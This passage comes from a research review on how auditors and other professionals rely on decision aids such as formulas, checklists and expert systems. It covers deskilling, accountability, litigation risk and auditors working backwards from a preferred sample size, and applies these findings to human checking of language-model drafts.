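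The theory is harder to test with experts. Sutton and colleagues say recent results on whether experts benefit from reliance are more questionable, and they blame systems that don't let the expert collaborate. That may be right, but researchers would need to define collaboration before an experiment begins. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by saying the system wasn't collaborative enough.

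### Evidence that people lose skill

Short experiments can show that people learn less with an aid, but the theory also covers years of professional work. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, tested auditors from three large international firms. Some of the firms' audit support systems, the software that guides staff through an audit, gave much more guidance than others. The auditors listed the main business risks in an industry they knew, without using their firm's system. Those from firms with more restrictive systems did worse, even though the auditors averaged about six years of experience.

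This test resembles what a reviewer does. To notice that a draft omits an important risk, a reviewer must already have that risk in mind or know where to look for it. Being able to list risks unaided is therefore useful even if the firm's software is always available.

But the researchers could not assign auditors to firms at random. A firm that buys a restrictive system may also recruit different people or train them differently. Auditors who are used to the system could also perform worse temporarily when it is taken away, and if they recover after a week of practice, they have not lost much skill.

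*Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2012 comparison by Stuart and Prawitt of two firms, one with much more formal audit procedures than the other. Auditors from both firms did equally well on two simple tasks, but those from the more formal firm did worse on two complex ones. Lower general ability would probably have affected their results on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were too easy to reveal it. The results fit the idea that these auditors lacked practice using their own judgment.

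A 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues gives better evidence about cause, though over a shorter period. One group learned an accounting task with a computerised knowledge system, and another searched printed materials. The computer group did better on its projects while it had the system. When both groups took a test several weeks later without any materials, the computer group remembered less and performed worse, a difference that a firm looking only at project quality would have missed.

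Experienced people can lose skill as well. Sutton and colleagues describe a company that automated some of the tax planning and compliance work in its finance department. When it withdrew the system a few years later, the people who used to do the work could no longer do it competently. In a case study of accountants, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), one accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Workers and managers may not notice the loss, because the work still gets done.

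People's confidence doesn't reliably show what they have learned. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, interviewed auditors at one of the four largest firms about its new support system. Junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily, but more experienced auditors doubted that the juniors could manage without the system. In a tax experiment with 114 people, Hageman, in *The Role of Confidence in Tax Return Preparation*, found that less experienced preparers were less confident before the task but more likely to be overconfident about their accuracy. They could therefore misjudge when their work needs another look.

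Loss of skill may not be inevitable. Arnold and colleagues trained 67 novice accountants over three days by having each work through six reconstructed client cases with a computer system. Some had a screen that grouped information the way experts do, and others had a generic screen. The system displayed explanations automatically for some participants and only on request for others. Both the expert layout and the automatic explanations led novices to organise their knowledge more like experts.

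Earlier experiments that simply provided explanations found no effect on learning, according to Hayes, so it may matter whether people have to look for them. Every participant in the training experiment had some version of the system, so the results show that some versions taught more than others, but not whether any taught as much as doing the work unaided. Audit firms interviewed for *AI Use in Auditing* plan to manage the risk by controlling how staff use AI and giving junior auditors more training. These plans are reasonable, but interviews cannot show whether they work.

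### A planned test with generative AI

Holmstrom and Peters plan two experiments on a related problem, with 120 auditors in each, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* The paper is a registered report proposal, which sets out hypotheses and methods before any data are collected, so it contains no results.

They expect auditors who hand a task to generative AI to become less motivated and then do worse on the next task. They base this on self-determination theory, which links people's motivation to three psychological needs: control over their actions, a sense of competence, and connection with others. An auditor who watches AI do the work may feel less in control and less skilled, and may also spend less time with colleagues.

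In the first experiment, junior auditors would examine a bank's estimate of its loan losses. Some would do the work themselves. Others would have a program like ChatGPT do most of it and would only document the outcome. Both groups would spend the same time and examine about the same number of loans, so differences in workload could not explain the results. The auditors would then answer questions about their motivation.

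The second experiment, preferably with more senior auditors, would add another task. After the first bank, each auditor would examine a different client's loan-loss estimate, this time without AI. The researchers would plant some problems visible on the surface and others that an auditor can find only by combining several pieces of information. They would record how long auditors spend on each piece and which problems they find.

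Before this second task, half the auditors would rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, and the other half would rank something unrelated. If AI harms judgment by reducing motivation, the exercise should help the auditors who used AI on the first task more than it helps those who didn't. The auditors who did the first task themselves would also have had more practice with loan losses, which might help them on the second task even though the researchers plan to avoid any overlap in information between the two. But practice alone would be a poor explanation for a larger benefit from the exercise among the AI users.

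Holmstrom and Peters chose a first task that the AI can complete properly without human help, so the experiments would not measure how well auditors check AI output. They could still reveal a harm that a study of checking would miss. An auditor who accepts a good AI analysis in the morning might look less carefully at a colleague's work, or a client's figures, in the afternoon.

### How people can rely too much and too little

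There is evidence for both over-reliance and under-reliance, and part of the difference comes from the aids researchers chose. An experiment with an aid that is nearly always right will mostly reveal people who reject good advice, while one with a deliberately faulty aid is designed to find people who follow bad advice. Neither kind of experiment measures how often each mistake occurs in ordinary work.

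| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the aid | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball awards (Arkes and colleagues) | 42 students | Right about 75% of the time | Those who knew more about baseball relied on it less |
| Bond ratings (Kaplan and colleagues) | 91 auditors | Statistical model with a known error rate | Relied on it less if told the rate |
| Tax liability (Glover and colleagues) | 44 students | Incomplete, and known to be | Relied on it even where it failed |
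| Loan-loss reserves (Swinney) | 29 auditors | Expert system | Followed it too far, especially when negative |
| Overhead costs (Briggs) | Laboratory participants | Accurate at first, then inaccurate | Tended to rely on it in both periods |

The same person can also make both mistakes. If an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user follows it 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, she rejects 16 pieces of good advice and accepts 16 pieces of bad advice. Her problem is that she can't tell good advice from bad, but an experimenter who looked only at the 80 cases would conclude that she relied on the aid too little, and one who looked only at the other 20 would conclude that she relied on it too much.

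In the table, students ignored a good baseball rule and auditors relied too much on an expert system, so the results do not divide neatly into students who trust aids and professionals who don't. Knowledge of the particular task seems to matter more than job title, because the students who rejected the baseball rule knew a lot about baseball. Sutton and colleagues describe a similar pattern in seven experiments that Logg and colleagues published in 2019, in which people generally preferred advice from an algorithm but experienced professionals did not.

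It also matters whether people have their own answer before they see the aid's. A baseball fan may already remember who won the award, but a student filling in a tax worksheet would have to do the calculation separately to get a figure to compare with the result. This comparison between experiments is only suggestive, since they also differed in their tasks, their aids and the effort needed to reject the advice.

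Forming their own answer first doesn't fully protect people from following a wrong aid. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues in which physicians dropped their own diagnosis when a computer system did not include it among its suggestions. They dropped a correct diagnosis in 5.2 percent of all cases. More experienced physicians were less likely to do this.

Swinney's result is consistent with the experiment in which auditors gave less weight to evidence from an AI system than to evidence from a human specialist. Swinney compared how much auditors relied on a machine's output with how much reliance was warranted, while the AI experiment compared their reliance on a machine and on a person.

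A tax partner reading a memo from a language model could easily show both patterns. She probably has a view on whether the client can take the deduction, so she may argue with the conclusion. She is less likely to have a view on what a court decided in a case she has never read. To form one, she would have to find and read the decision, which is the work she hoped to avoid by using the model.

These experiments predict that professionals will most often accept fabricated or incomplete AI text when they have no answer of their own and can check the text only by redoing the work, and that inexperienced people are at greatest risk. They also predict, with less certainty, that people who leave such work to a model for years will get worse at noticing what it gets wrong or leaves out.

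## Does holding people accountable improve their use of an aid?

Firms often respond to careless work by holding people accountable, so that they expect to have to answer to someone for a judgment or for how they reached it. Experiments often create this expectation with a justification requirement, an instruction to explain the judgment, usually in writing. Accountability seems like a remedy for both over-reliance and under-reliance. A student who follows a faulty tax worksheet to save effort might do the missing calculation if someone were going to ask about it, and a baseball expert might reconsider before ignoring a good rule.

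In the best-known test in accounting, pressure of this kind helped auditors who had no aid and harmed those who had one.

### Bond ratings under pressure

In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, Ashton (1990) had 182 auditors use three financial measures for each company to predict which of four rating categories its bonds fell into. Some auditors also had a formula that combined the measures. Among both those with the formula and those without it, some worked under no added pressure, while others competed for a cash prize, received feedback or had to justify their ratings in writing.

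*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 studies, gives the average scores of the auditors who had no formula.

| Pressure | Correct ratings without the formula | What the pressure did to auditors with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 | (comparison group) |
| Cash prize | 5.58 | Less reliance, lower accuracy |
| Feedback | 5.55 | Less reliance, lower accuracy |
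| Written justification | 5.31 | Less reliance, lower accuracy |

The best two of 51 participants each won a prize worth about $121 in 1997 money. Offering the prize raised the average score of unaided auditors by about 20 percent and roughly halved the variance, so it may have helped most where auditors would otherwise have taken little care.

According to Hayes, auditors who had the formula relied on it when they were under no extra pressure. They probably didn't follow it exactly, though. Only two of the 91 auditors used a bond formula consistently, and those 91 seem to be the ones who had the formula in this experiment.

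Ashton's explanation is that the formula puts pressure on people by setting an implicit standard of performance. Adding a prize or a justification requirement may then create too much pressure. *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance* (Bonner and Sprinkle, 2002) describes the underlying theory, in which effort and performance rise with arousal up to a moderate level and then fall as people become anxious.

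Camerer and Hogarth have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve anxiety. People under pressure work harder, and an auditor without a formula can use that effort to study the three measures. A formula already captures most of the information in the measures, so an auditor who has one puts the extra effort into adjusting its answer or replacing it with her own, which usually makes the answer worse. This explanation fits the fall in reliance better, since anxiety could just as easily make people rely more on a formula.

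The prize may also have given auditors a good reason to abandon the formula. Suppose a formula gets 10 of 20 ratings right. Everyone who copies it scores 10, but the best two in a large group will probably score 12 or 13. An auditor who wants the prize has to depart from the formula somewhere, even if that lowers her expected score. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* attributes the difference between its results and Ashton's to this tournament and to the formula's accuracy of only 50 percent. With four categories to choose from, 50 percent is about twice as good as guessing, but the auditors may have thought it was no better than chance.

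But a tournament can't explain why feedback and written justification had the same effect as the prize. It also can't explain the experiment in which students judged who had graduated with honours, because Arkes and colleagues paid a flat 10 cents for each correct answer. The formula was right 70 percent of the time, unpaid students 66 percent, and paid students 63 percent.

That difference is small, and a newer experiment found the opposite. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, asked 171 people, most of them students, to predict the first-year grades of university applicants. Everyone saw a formula's prediction for each applicant. Participants who could earn up to €5 for accurate predictions stayed slightly closer to the formula than those who could not. A ten-minute video on why formulas tend to beat personal judgment had a larger effect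 than the money.

In a 1992 experiment by Ashton with 59 auditors and the same kind of task, a justification requirement and a formula each improved accuracy and consistency. This may not conflict with Ashton's 1990 experiment, because an average benefit can hide harm to one group. If justification adds one correct rating for auditors without a formula and removes a third of a correct rating for auditors with one, the average effect is still positive. But the claim that justification makes people drop a good formula rests mainly on the 1990 experiment, so it needs some caution.

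### Mistakes that effort can fix

Accountability makes people try harder, so it should help only where lack of effort caused the mistake. In 1993, Kennedy divided biases in auditing into those that come from too little effort and those that come from the information a person is working with, including what she remembers.

Recency bias is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one read last. Two people who read the same good and bad news about a company in different orders may therefore reach different conclusions. The bias comes from too little effort, and rereading the file would correct it. In Kennedy's experiment, accountability reduced recency bias among business students, while auditors didn't show the bias whether they were accountable or not.

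Hindsight bias, by contrast, can't be corrected by thinking harder. A reviewer who knows that a company later failed will find the warning signs obvious, and Kennedy found in 1995 that accountability did not help with this. A false statement in a language model's memo creates a similar problem. If the memo misdescribes a court decision, a tax adviser can reflect on it for an hour, but she will be working from the wrong facts until she reads the decision itself.

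Effort also helps more with some kinds of remembering than others. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1992 experiment in which Libby and Lipe showed people 28 internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and theft. Participants who were paid 10 cents for each control they remembered worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee and recalled more controls (12.0 against 9.8 on average). When the task was only to recognise controls on a new list, payment made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8). Noticing that a draft leaves something out is more like recall, because the missing item isn't there to be recognised. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for review, but these participants had just studied the list, and more effort won't help a reviewer recall a court decision she never knew about.

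Tan and Kao (1999), in *Accountability effects on auditors' performance*, measured auditors' knowledge and problem-solving ability and tested whether accountability improved their performance on tasks at three levels of complexity. Accountability made no difference on the simplest task. It helped auditors with high knowledge on the middle task, but on the most complex task it helped only those with both high knowledge and high problem-solving ability.

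Awasthi and Pratt found a similar result with payment in 1990. They gave people judgment problems and paid some of them about $2.42 for each correct answer. Paid participants spent 5.7 minutes, compared with 4.2 for unpaid participants, but their error rate was only slightly lower, at 41 percent instead of 46. Among those who scored high on a test of perceptual skill, the error rate was 21 percent with payment and 44 percent without. Nearly everyone who was paid apparently worked harder, but the benefit went mostly to people with high perceptual skill.

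*Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* contrasts Tan and Kao's result with a 1997 study by Chang, Ho and Liao, who found that the effect of accountability did not depend on task complexity. The participants in the 1997 study were students solving general problems, so Tan and Kao's result, which came from auditors, seems more relevant here. But Tan and Kao used a different task for each level of complexity, and those tasks could have differed in other ways.

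The result for simple tasks may not apply to checking citations. Accountability can't help much with a simple task if everyone already does it properly. Looking up forty citations is also simple, but it is tedious, and the likely failure is that people stop doing it. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, payment improved performance in all three studies of clerical work, such as copying data between forms. They think this is because people lose interest in dull work and a reward keeps them careful. Accountability might do the same for citation checks.

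### Irrelevant facts

More care can also lead people to use information that they should ignore. In 1992 Hackenbrack asked auditors how much various facts about a company changed its risk of fraudulent reporting. Their judgments became less extreme when irrelevant facts accompanied the relevant ones, which is called the dilution effect. For example, an auditor might put the risk of fraud at 40 percent after learning that a company has a weak board and unusually high debt, then lower it to 30 percent after reading a list of the company's paid staff holidays.

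Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, discuss two possible explanations for dilution. People may compare the company with their mental picture of a fraudulent one, so that each ordinary detail makes it look less similar. Or participants may assume the experimenter had a reason for including each fact, in which case dilution would be partly a product of the experiment. Eilifsen and colleagues prefer the first explanation because auditors separate relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. But someone reading a memo may also assume that the writer chose each fact for a reason, so dilution could occur there under either explanation.

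Hoffman and Patton found in 1997 that auditors' judgments showed the dilution effect whether or not the auditors were accountable. In a study the same year, Glover also found that accountability made no difference, but that time pressure reduced the effect. The time-pressure result doesn't fit well with the idea that dilution comes from laziness, since people in a hurry should then have done worse. They may have had time only for the most important facts. In an earlier experiment outside accounting, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people diluted their judgments more than others because they tried to use all the information in front of them.

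The evidence from auditors is mixed. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* cites a 2006 study by Favere-Marchesi and Pincus in which accountability did affect how often dilution occurred and how strong it was. Experience seems to help more consistently, at least in Shelton's 1999 study, where managers and partners were less influenced by irrelevant facts than audit seniors were.

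Wood tested whether a checklist of red flags would help auditors focus on relevant evidence. In the experiment, 140 audit seniors from four of the largest firms assessed the fraud risk of a textbook publisher, some of them with the checklist. Instead, those with the checklist lowered their estimates more in response to irrelevant facts than those without it. Wood suggests that the checklist gave them a picture of a typical fraudulent company, and they counted anything that didn't match it as reassuring.

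Changing the question worked better. Eilifsen and colleagues gave some auditors the information as frequencies and asked them to answer in frequencies too, such as a number of companies out of a hundred, instead of as a probability. This reduced dilution but did not remove it. The improvement was greatest when the irrelevant facts were favourable to the company, which is useful because a dishonest manager has an incentive to supply such facts.

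A language model can produce a long memo in which every sentence is true but half are irrelevant. These experiments suggest that warning readers to take the memo seriously would not, by itself, stop the irrelevant sentences from weakening their response to the memo's one alarming fact.

### Who is asking, and about what

Some forms of accountability make judgment worse. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer for their judgment to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, want an accurate answer, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how the judgment was reached than about how it turned out.

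People who know what their audience wants to hear can save effort by agreeing with it. This is a familiar danger in tax work, where researchers have also tested requiring people to justify their decisions. If people have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

An audit reviewer meets several of these conditions. She knows the work and has an obvious right to ask about it. But a junior who has worked with her for two years probably knows what she thinks, and may write the justification after reaching the conclusion. Similarly, if a firm's staff learn only after approving a language model's draft that they must explain why they approved it, Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that the firm will get good explanations without better checking.

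Whether a firm judges auditors by process or by outcome matters most when luck affects the result. An auditor who predicts that a company will survive can follow every sensible step and still be wrong. She may then drop a good formula after one miss if her firm judges her by the outcome, but she can defend her method if it judges her by the process. But auditors in Ashton's experiment relied less on the formula when they had to justify their judgments, even though this also meant explaining their process. One possible reason is that "I followed the formula" looks like a thin explanation to an auditor who thinks she should have reasons of her own. The output of the expert system in Swinney's experiment would have been easier to cite.

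Some of the most relevant evidence on checking comes from outside accounting. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to fly a simulated aircraft by following a moving target, watching gauges and responding to events. An automated aid alerted them to problems and recommended actions, but it sometimes gave a wrong recommendation or failed to report a problem. The gauges showed the true state of the system. The researchers measured automation bias, which meant following a wrong recommendation from the aid or missing a problem it hadn't reported.

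The researchers made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for one part of it, such as the accuracy of their decisions, their speed of response or how well they followed the target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Accountability for the other parts did not have this benefit. Similarly, Bonner and Sprinkle describe how people direct their effort to whichever part of the work earns them money. A manager who asks only whether a memo was on time is therefore unlikely to get better checking.

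This experiment is closer than Ashton's to the checking of language-model text, because participants could find the right answer by looking at another source. Ashton's auditors had no such source, so they could only put extra effort into their own judgment. But glancing at a gauge in the simulator takes much less time than finding and reading a court decision, so the effect of accountability may be weaker where checking takes an hour.

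There is also some doubt about whether accountability helps professionals. In a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable had no clear effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer mistakes, but this was a correlation, and those pilots may have been more careful people. Professionals who expect scrutiny every day may not change much when a researcher or a firm tells them to expect it.

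### Penalties and lawsuits

When the consequences of a mistake become more serious, auditors have moved away from an aid in some experiments and towards it in others.

Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997) asked 118 auditors to assess the likelihood of management fraud in a series of cases and choose an audit plan for each with the help of a computerised checklist. Hayes reports that auditors tended to ignore the checklist's recommendation once the researchers attached penalties to poor choices. Some moved away from it on purpose, which the researchers called intentional shifting.

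*The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) found the opposite in an experiment that also had 118 participants. Audit practitioners relied more on an aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high or the client's internal controls were weak. When both risks were high, the threat of a lawsuit made auditors think more about how well they could defend themselves legally. This increased their reliance on the aid, even as they lost confidence in the quality of their own judgments.

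A larger experiment supports this result. In *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, 235 auditors from two of the largest firms judged whether a manufacturer had set aside enough for customers who would not pay. They proposed an adjustment before and after seeing advice from an aid that had been right in 8 of 10 past cases. Reliance measures how far they moved toward the aid's figure, where 1 means all the way.

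| Condition | Average reliance when low | Average reliance when high |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation risk | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Time pressure | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Task complexity | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| All three together | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Auditors almost ignored the aid when they had plenty of time, a clear task and little fear of a lawsuit, but almost copied it when they were short of time, had an unclear task and feared being sued. Time pressure had the largest separate effect, so a firm that threatens its staff with consequences while cutting their hours gives them two reasons to accept the aid's recommendations.

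The researchers gave each auditor advice on one case and measured how far the auditor's judgment moved towards the aid's. They had no true answer to compare these judgments with, so the results don't show that auditors became more accurate.

### Why the direction changed

The best explanation is that an auditor who is sued can defend herself by pointing out that she followed a respected procedure, whereas in the laboratory a wrong answer automatically costs her money, whatever procedure she followed. The results from Gomaa and colleagues support this directly, because auditors relied more on the aid as they thought more about their legal defence, without becoming more confident that they were right.

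Repeated penalties may also make people experiment. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) had participants make the same kind of decision many times and varied how severely errors reduced their score. Paying people for performance helped when the scoring was lenient, but when it was harsh, paid participants changed their approach more often and did worse. The auditors in the penalty experiment also worked through a series of cases, while those in the 235-auditor experiment judged only one, so they had no opportunity to try a different approach on a later case.

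A third possibility is that moving away from the aid was partly sensible. Suppose an auditor loses 10 points for missing a fraud and 1 point for doing unnecessary extra work. If the probability of fraud is *p*, the expected loss is 10*p* with an ordinary audit plan and 1 − *p* with an extended one. The extended plan is better whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the penalty for missing a fraud rises to 100 points, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. If a checklist then puts the risk at 5 percent and recommends an ordinary plan, an auditor who believes the estimate should still reject the recommendation, because it doesn't take the new penalty into account.

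This might also explain why later researchers describe the penalty experiment differently. Hayes counts it as evidence that penalties reduce reliance, while *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* cites it as evidence that auditors rely more on aids when an audit failure costs more. If penalties make auditors more cautious, auditors will agree more often with an aid that recommends extra work and less often with one that recommends an ordinary plan. Their apparent reliance would then depend on the cases the experimenter chose.

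### What judges and jurors make of an override

Auditors who follow an aid to protect themselves legally may get less protection than they hope. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, gave American judges a case of alleged audit failure. Analytical procedures are comparisons, such as this year's sales against last year's, that help auditors find figures that look wrong. The aid in the case was meant to help with these comparisons but had failed to isolate an error in the accounts. Judges assigned no less liability to auditors who had used the aid fully than to auditors who had no aid. They assigned more liability to auditors who had used it only partly.

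So following the aid didn't protect auditors, but departing from it counted against them. Judges may have treated the aid as the firm's own standard of proper work, as the researchers expected. In a 2002 experiment by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton, jurors also held auditors more responsible when the auditors had overridden a highly reliable aid.

Courts also see a biased sample of overrides. When an auditor rejects the aid's advice and turns out to be right, there is usually nothing to sue about, so judges and jurors hear about the overrides that went wrong, with the aid's better advice in the file. An auditor who understands this has a reason to follow the aid even when she thinks it is mistaken, especially if the aid has a good record.

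A language model's draft may not protect its user from blame in the same way. A professional who sends a client a citation to a non-existent case can hardly blame the firm's software, since a simple search would have exposed the mistake. Failing to mention a relevant case is easier to excuse, because a careful person might have missed it too. If fear of blame guides how people check, they will probably look harder for fabrications than for omissions.

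These experiments predict that professionals will check more of a language model's factual claims if they know in advance that they must answer for accuracy and have the time and sources to check. Accountability will help much less with noticing omissions, especially if they don't know the subject well. Fear of blame may also lead them to accept a wrong conclusion from a tool their firm has approved.

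## What happens when a formula or checklist is compulsory?

In most of the experiments so far, people could ignore the aid. Accounting firms often remove that choice by making a formula or checklist a required part of the workpapers. But auditors still supply the information that goes into a compulsory aid, so they can formally comply with it while still relying on their own judgment.

### One word and nine fewer items

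The clearest evidence concerns the AICPA's version of the sample-size formula:

sample size = (book value ÷ tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

Book value is the amount the company has recorded, and the assurance factor is higher when the auditor needs more assurance from the sample.

*Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001) reproduces the 1999 version of the formula with a case about a company that makes parts for small appliances. The company has total assets of $50,783,000, including $3,758,000 of supplies for repairing its machines. The AICPA's worksheet sets materiality for the whole audit at $178,000 plus 0.312 percent of total assets above $30 million, or about $242,800. Tolerable misstatement is two thirds of that, or about $161,900. Dividing the book value of the supplies by tolerable misstatement gives 23.2.

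An auditor has little room for opinion up to this point. To find the assurance factor, though, she has to pick one phrase for the risk that the account is wrong and the company's own controls have missed it, and another for how far she relies on her other tests of the account. The factor runs from 1 to 3. Multiplying each factor by 23.2 gives these sample sizes:

| Risk of error despite controls | No reliance on other tests | Little | Moderate | Substantial |
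|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 70 | 63 | 53 | 46 |
| Slightly below maximum | 63 | 56 | 46 | 37 |
| Moderate | 53 | 49 | 37 | 28 |
| Low | 46 | 37 | 28 | 23 |

Suppose an auditor rates both the risk and her reliance on other tests as moderate. The formula gives 37 items, but she had expected to inspect about 30. Some of the supplies are in remote places, and the case materials describe a small sample as desirable. A sample of 30 would need a factor of about 1.3, and the nearest in the table is 1.2. If she changes her reliance on other tests from "moderate" to "substantial", the formula gives 28.

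The formula comes from a sampling method that gives every recorded dollar the same chance of selection, so the added risk from that change can be estimated. Suppose the account is wrong by exactly the tolerable misstatement, entirely because of items that don't exist. Each selected dollar then has a 4.3 percent chance of belonging to a false item. The chance that a sample of *n* misses all of them is (1 − 0.043)^*n*, which is about 20 percent for 37 items and 29 percent for 28. The higher risk is acceptable if the other tests really are strong, but nothing offsets it if the auditor changed the word only to get a smaller sample.

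### Comparing groups of auditors

Researchers call this working backwards. Kachelmeier and Messier found signs of it in 1990 with an earlier version of the formula. As Farewell describes the design, some auditors chose a sample size by intuition and others used the formula. A third group supplied the inputs without knowing how the researchers would combine them. When the researchers put this group's inputs into the formula, the samples were significantly larger than those of the auditors who used the formula themselves.

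Both groups read the same case and chose the same kinds of input, but only one could see the sample size its inputs produced. Hayes describes the auditors in that group as picking a sample size first and then adjusting the inputs to get it. This is the natural explanation, but it goes a little further than a comparison of groups can show, because some auditors may have seen a surprisingly large sample and honestly reconsidered the risk.

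Auditors who used the formula still chose larger samples than those who relied on intuition, so requiring it seems to have had a partial effect.

The AICPA then revised its guidance, changing the range of the assurance factor from 1.5 to 6 to a range of 1 to 3, which produced smaller samples. Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen (2001), in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance*, tested the new version on 149 experienced auditors. Auditors should have had less reason to resist the formula, because it no longer led to larger samples than intuition did, but they still worked backwards from the sample size they wanted.

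Some of these auditors also had the worksheet for tolerable misstatement. It raised sample sizes only marginally and did not stop auditors from working backwards, but it made sample sizes vary much less. That makes sense, because the worksheet fixes one input and leaves the auditor still free to choose the other.

Consistent sample sizes might count as a success for a firm that wants its teams to work alike, but they are weak evidence that auditors are answering a form's questions honestly. Auditors can also reach similar sample sizes by aiming for the same customary number, and in Farewell's experiment the samples varied less after auditors had changed their inputs.

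In a later review of sampling research, Elder and co-authors also found that auditors may try to reduce testing by understating risks and the assurance they need. They caution that some of this research predates current risk assessment standards.

### Watching auditors change their answers

Farewell looked for direct evidence with process tracing, recording each step a person takes during a task. Audit seniors and managers from one international firm worked through the appliance case on a computer. They entered their inputs, saw the sample size and could then accept it or go back. Some used their own firm's formula and others used the AICPA's. The main comparison covered 70 of the 134 participants, leaving out 24 who had entered wrong figures from the case and another 40 who had the firm's formula but had never used it.

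Of the 70 auditors, 21 (30 percent) went back and changed an input. They included 15 of the 46 who used their own firm's formula and 6 of the 24 who used the AICPA's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice with an aid therefore doesn't seem to stop people from working backwards, although Farewell doubts that these auditors were familiar with their firm's formula, since many had used it little.

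The 30 percent could be too high, because Farewell counted anyone who revised an input, including people correcting a mistake. It could also be too low, because the software could not detect an auditor who did the arithmetic in her head and entered convenient answers the first time.

The auditors were also less skilled at this than the term suggests. Of all the participants, nine thought the first figure was too small. Four of them increased it, three ended with the same figure, and two ended with a smaller one. On average, auditors who changed their inputs reduced their samples, but the reductions were too uneven to rule out chance. So it would be wrong to assume that everyone who works backwards is trying to avoid work.

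There was some sign that working backwards did harm. An auditor who has tested more of a company's controls and found them sound should need a smaller sample. The correlation between the number of controls auditors assumed had been tested and the sample size was −0.25 before any changes and −0.18 afterwards. Farewell concludes that working backwards reduces or eliminates this relationship, but across all the auditors it only weakened the relationship, which was not strong to begin with.

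The firm's rules gave auditors a reason to work backwards from the sample size they wanted. Anyone who departed from the formula's sample size by 10 or more had to write a memo justifying it. The memo requirement works much like a penalty for overriding an aid, since disagreeing openly takes time and attracts attention. Changing an input required no memo, and in the file the auditor would appear to have followed the formula exactly.

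An auditor who works backwards may still have a better number than the formula's. The older formula required more testing than experienced auditors thought necessary, and the AICPA later lowered the factors. But the auditor gets her number by recording something she doesn't believe, such as that her other tests are strong. A reviewer can't see from the file that she disagreed with the formula, and next year's team may plan its work around a strength that nobody found. If she had written "the formula gives 37 and I think 28 is enough", a reviewer could have argued with her.

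### Red flags and the fraud judgment

A checklist can mislead people even when they fill it in honestly. In her 1989 experiment, Pincus gave some auditors a red-flags questionnaire to complete while they assessed the risk of fraud in a case. Hayes reports that these auditors gathered information more completely and uniformly than auditors without the questionnaire, which is what firms want from it.

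The questionnaire did not improve the auditors' judgment of fraud. According to Wood, it made no significant difference in a case without fraud, and in a case with fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't, even though they had collected more of the evidence.

Pincus could not tell why, but suggested that auditors without the form concentrated on the bad signs, while those with it considered a more balanced mixture of good, neutral and bad ones. For example, an auditor might work through 30 questions and find four serious red flags and 26 reassuring answers. She may feel that the company did well overall, although the 26 answers don't explain away the four red flags. An auditor without the list might have noticed only three of the flags but concentrated on them.

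This is one of several fraud experiments with discouraging results. Asare and Wright found in 2004 that auditors with a standard risk checklist were less effective at identifying fraud than those without one. But in a 2006 experiment by Bierstaker and Thibodeau, auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls found more weaknesses than auditors without it. The fraud experiments therefore don't show that checklists are dysfunctional in general, although Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) note in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* that people often interpret such experiments that way.

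The difference may lie in what the auditors had to do with their answers. A missing approval on a payment is a weakness in itself, so an auditor who finds it has finished that part of the job. A red flag for fraud matters only in combination with other evidence, and a plain list of flags doesn't show how to combine them. If this is right, a checklist helps people find things but doesn't help them weigh what they find. *More than a tick box* (Burian, Clebone and Dismukes, 2018) reports a similarly mixed record for checklists in medicine.

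### A complete list and a doubtful method

van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, tested whether a checklist could affect a judgment that it had nothing to do with. Their participants were 55 auditors at two Dutch offices of one of the four largest firms. Each read two cases in which a company used an aggressive accounting method that broke no explicit rule. In one case the company wrote down a patent in a way that lowered this year's profit and left a reserve for later. In the other it recognised revenue from a construction contract in a way that raised this year's profit.

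Half the auditors first completed a checklist of the facts that accounting standards require a company to disclose. The checklist was taken from one in actual use. The company had disclosed every relevant item in both cases. Complete disclosure does not show whether its methods were appropriate, since a company can fully describe a doubtful method.

| Average acceptability (11-point scale) | No checklist | Checklist |
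|---|---|---|
| Patent write-down | 4.21 | 6.22 |
| Construction contract | 4.21 | 5.78 |

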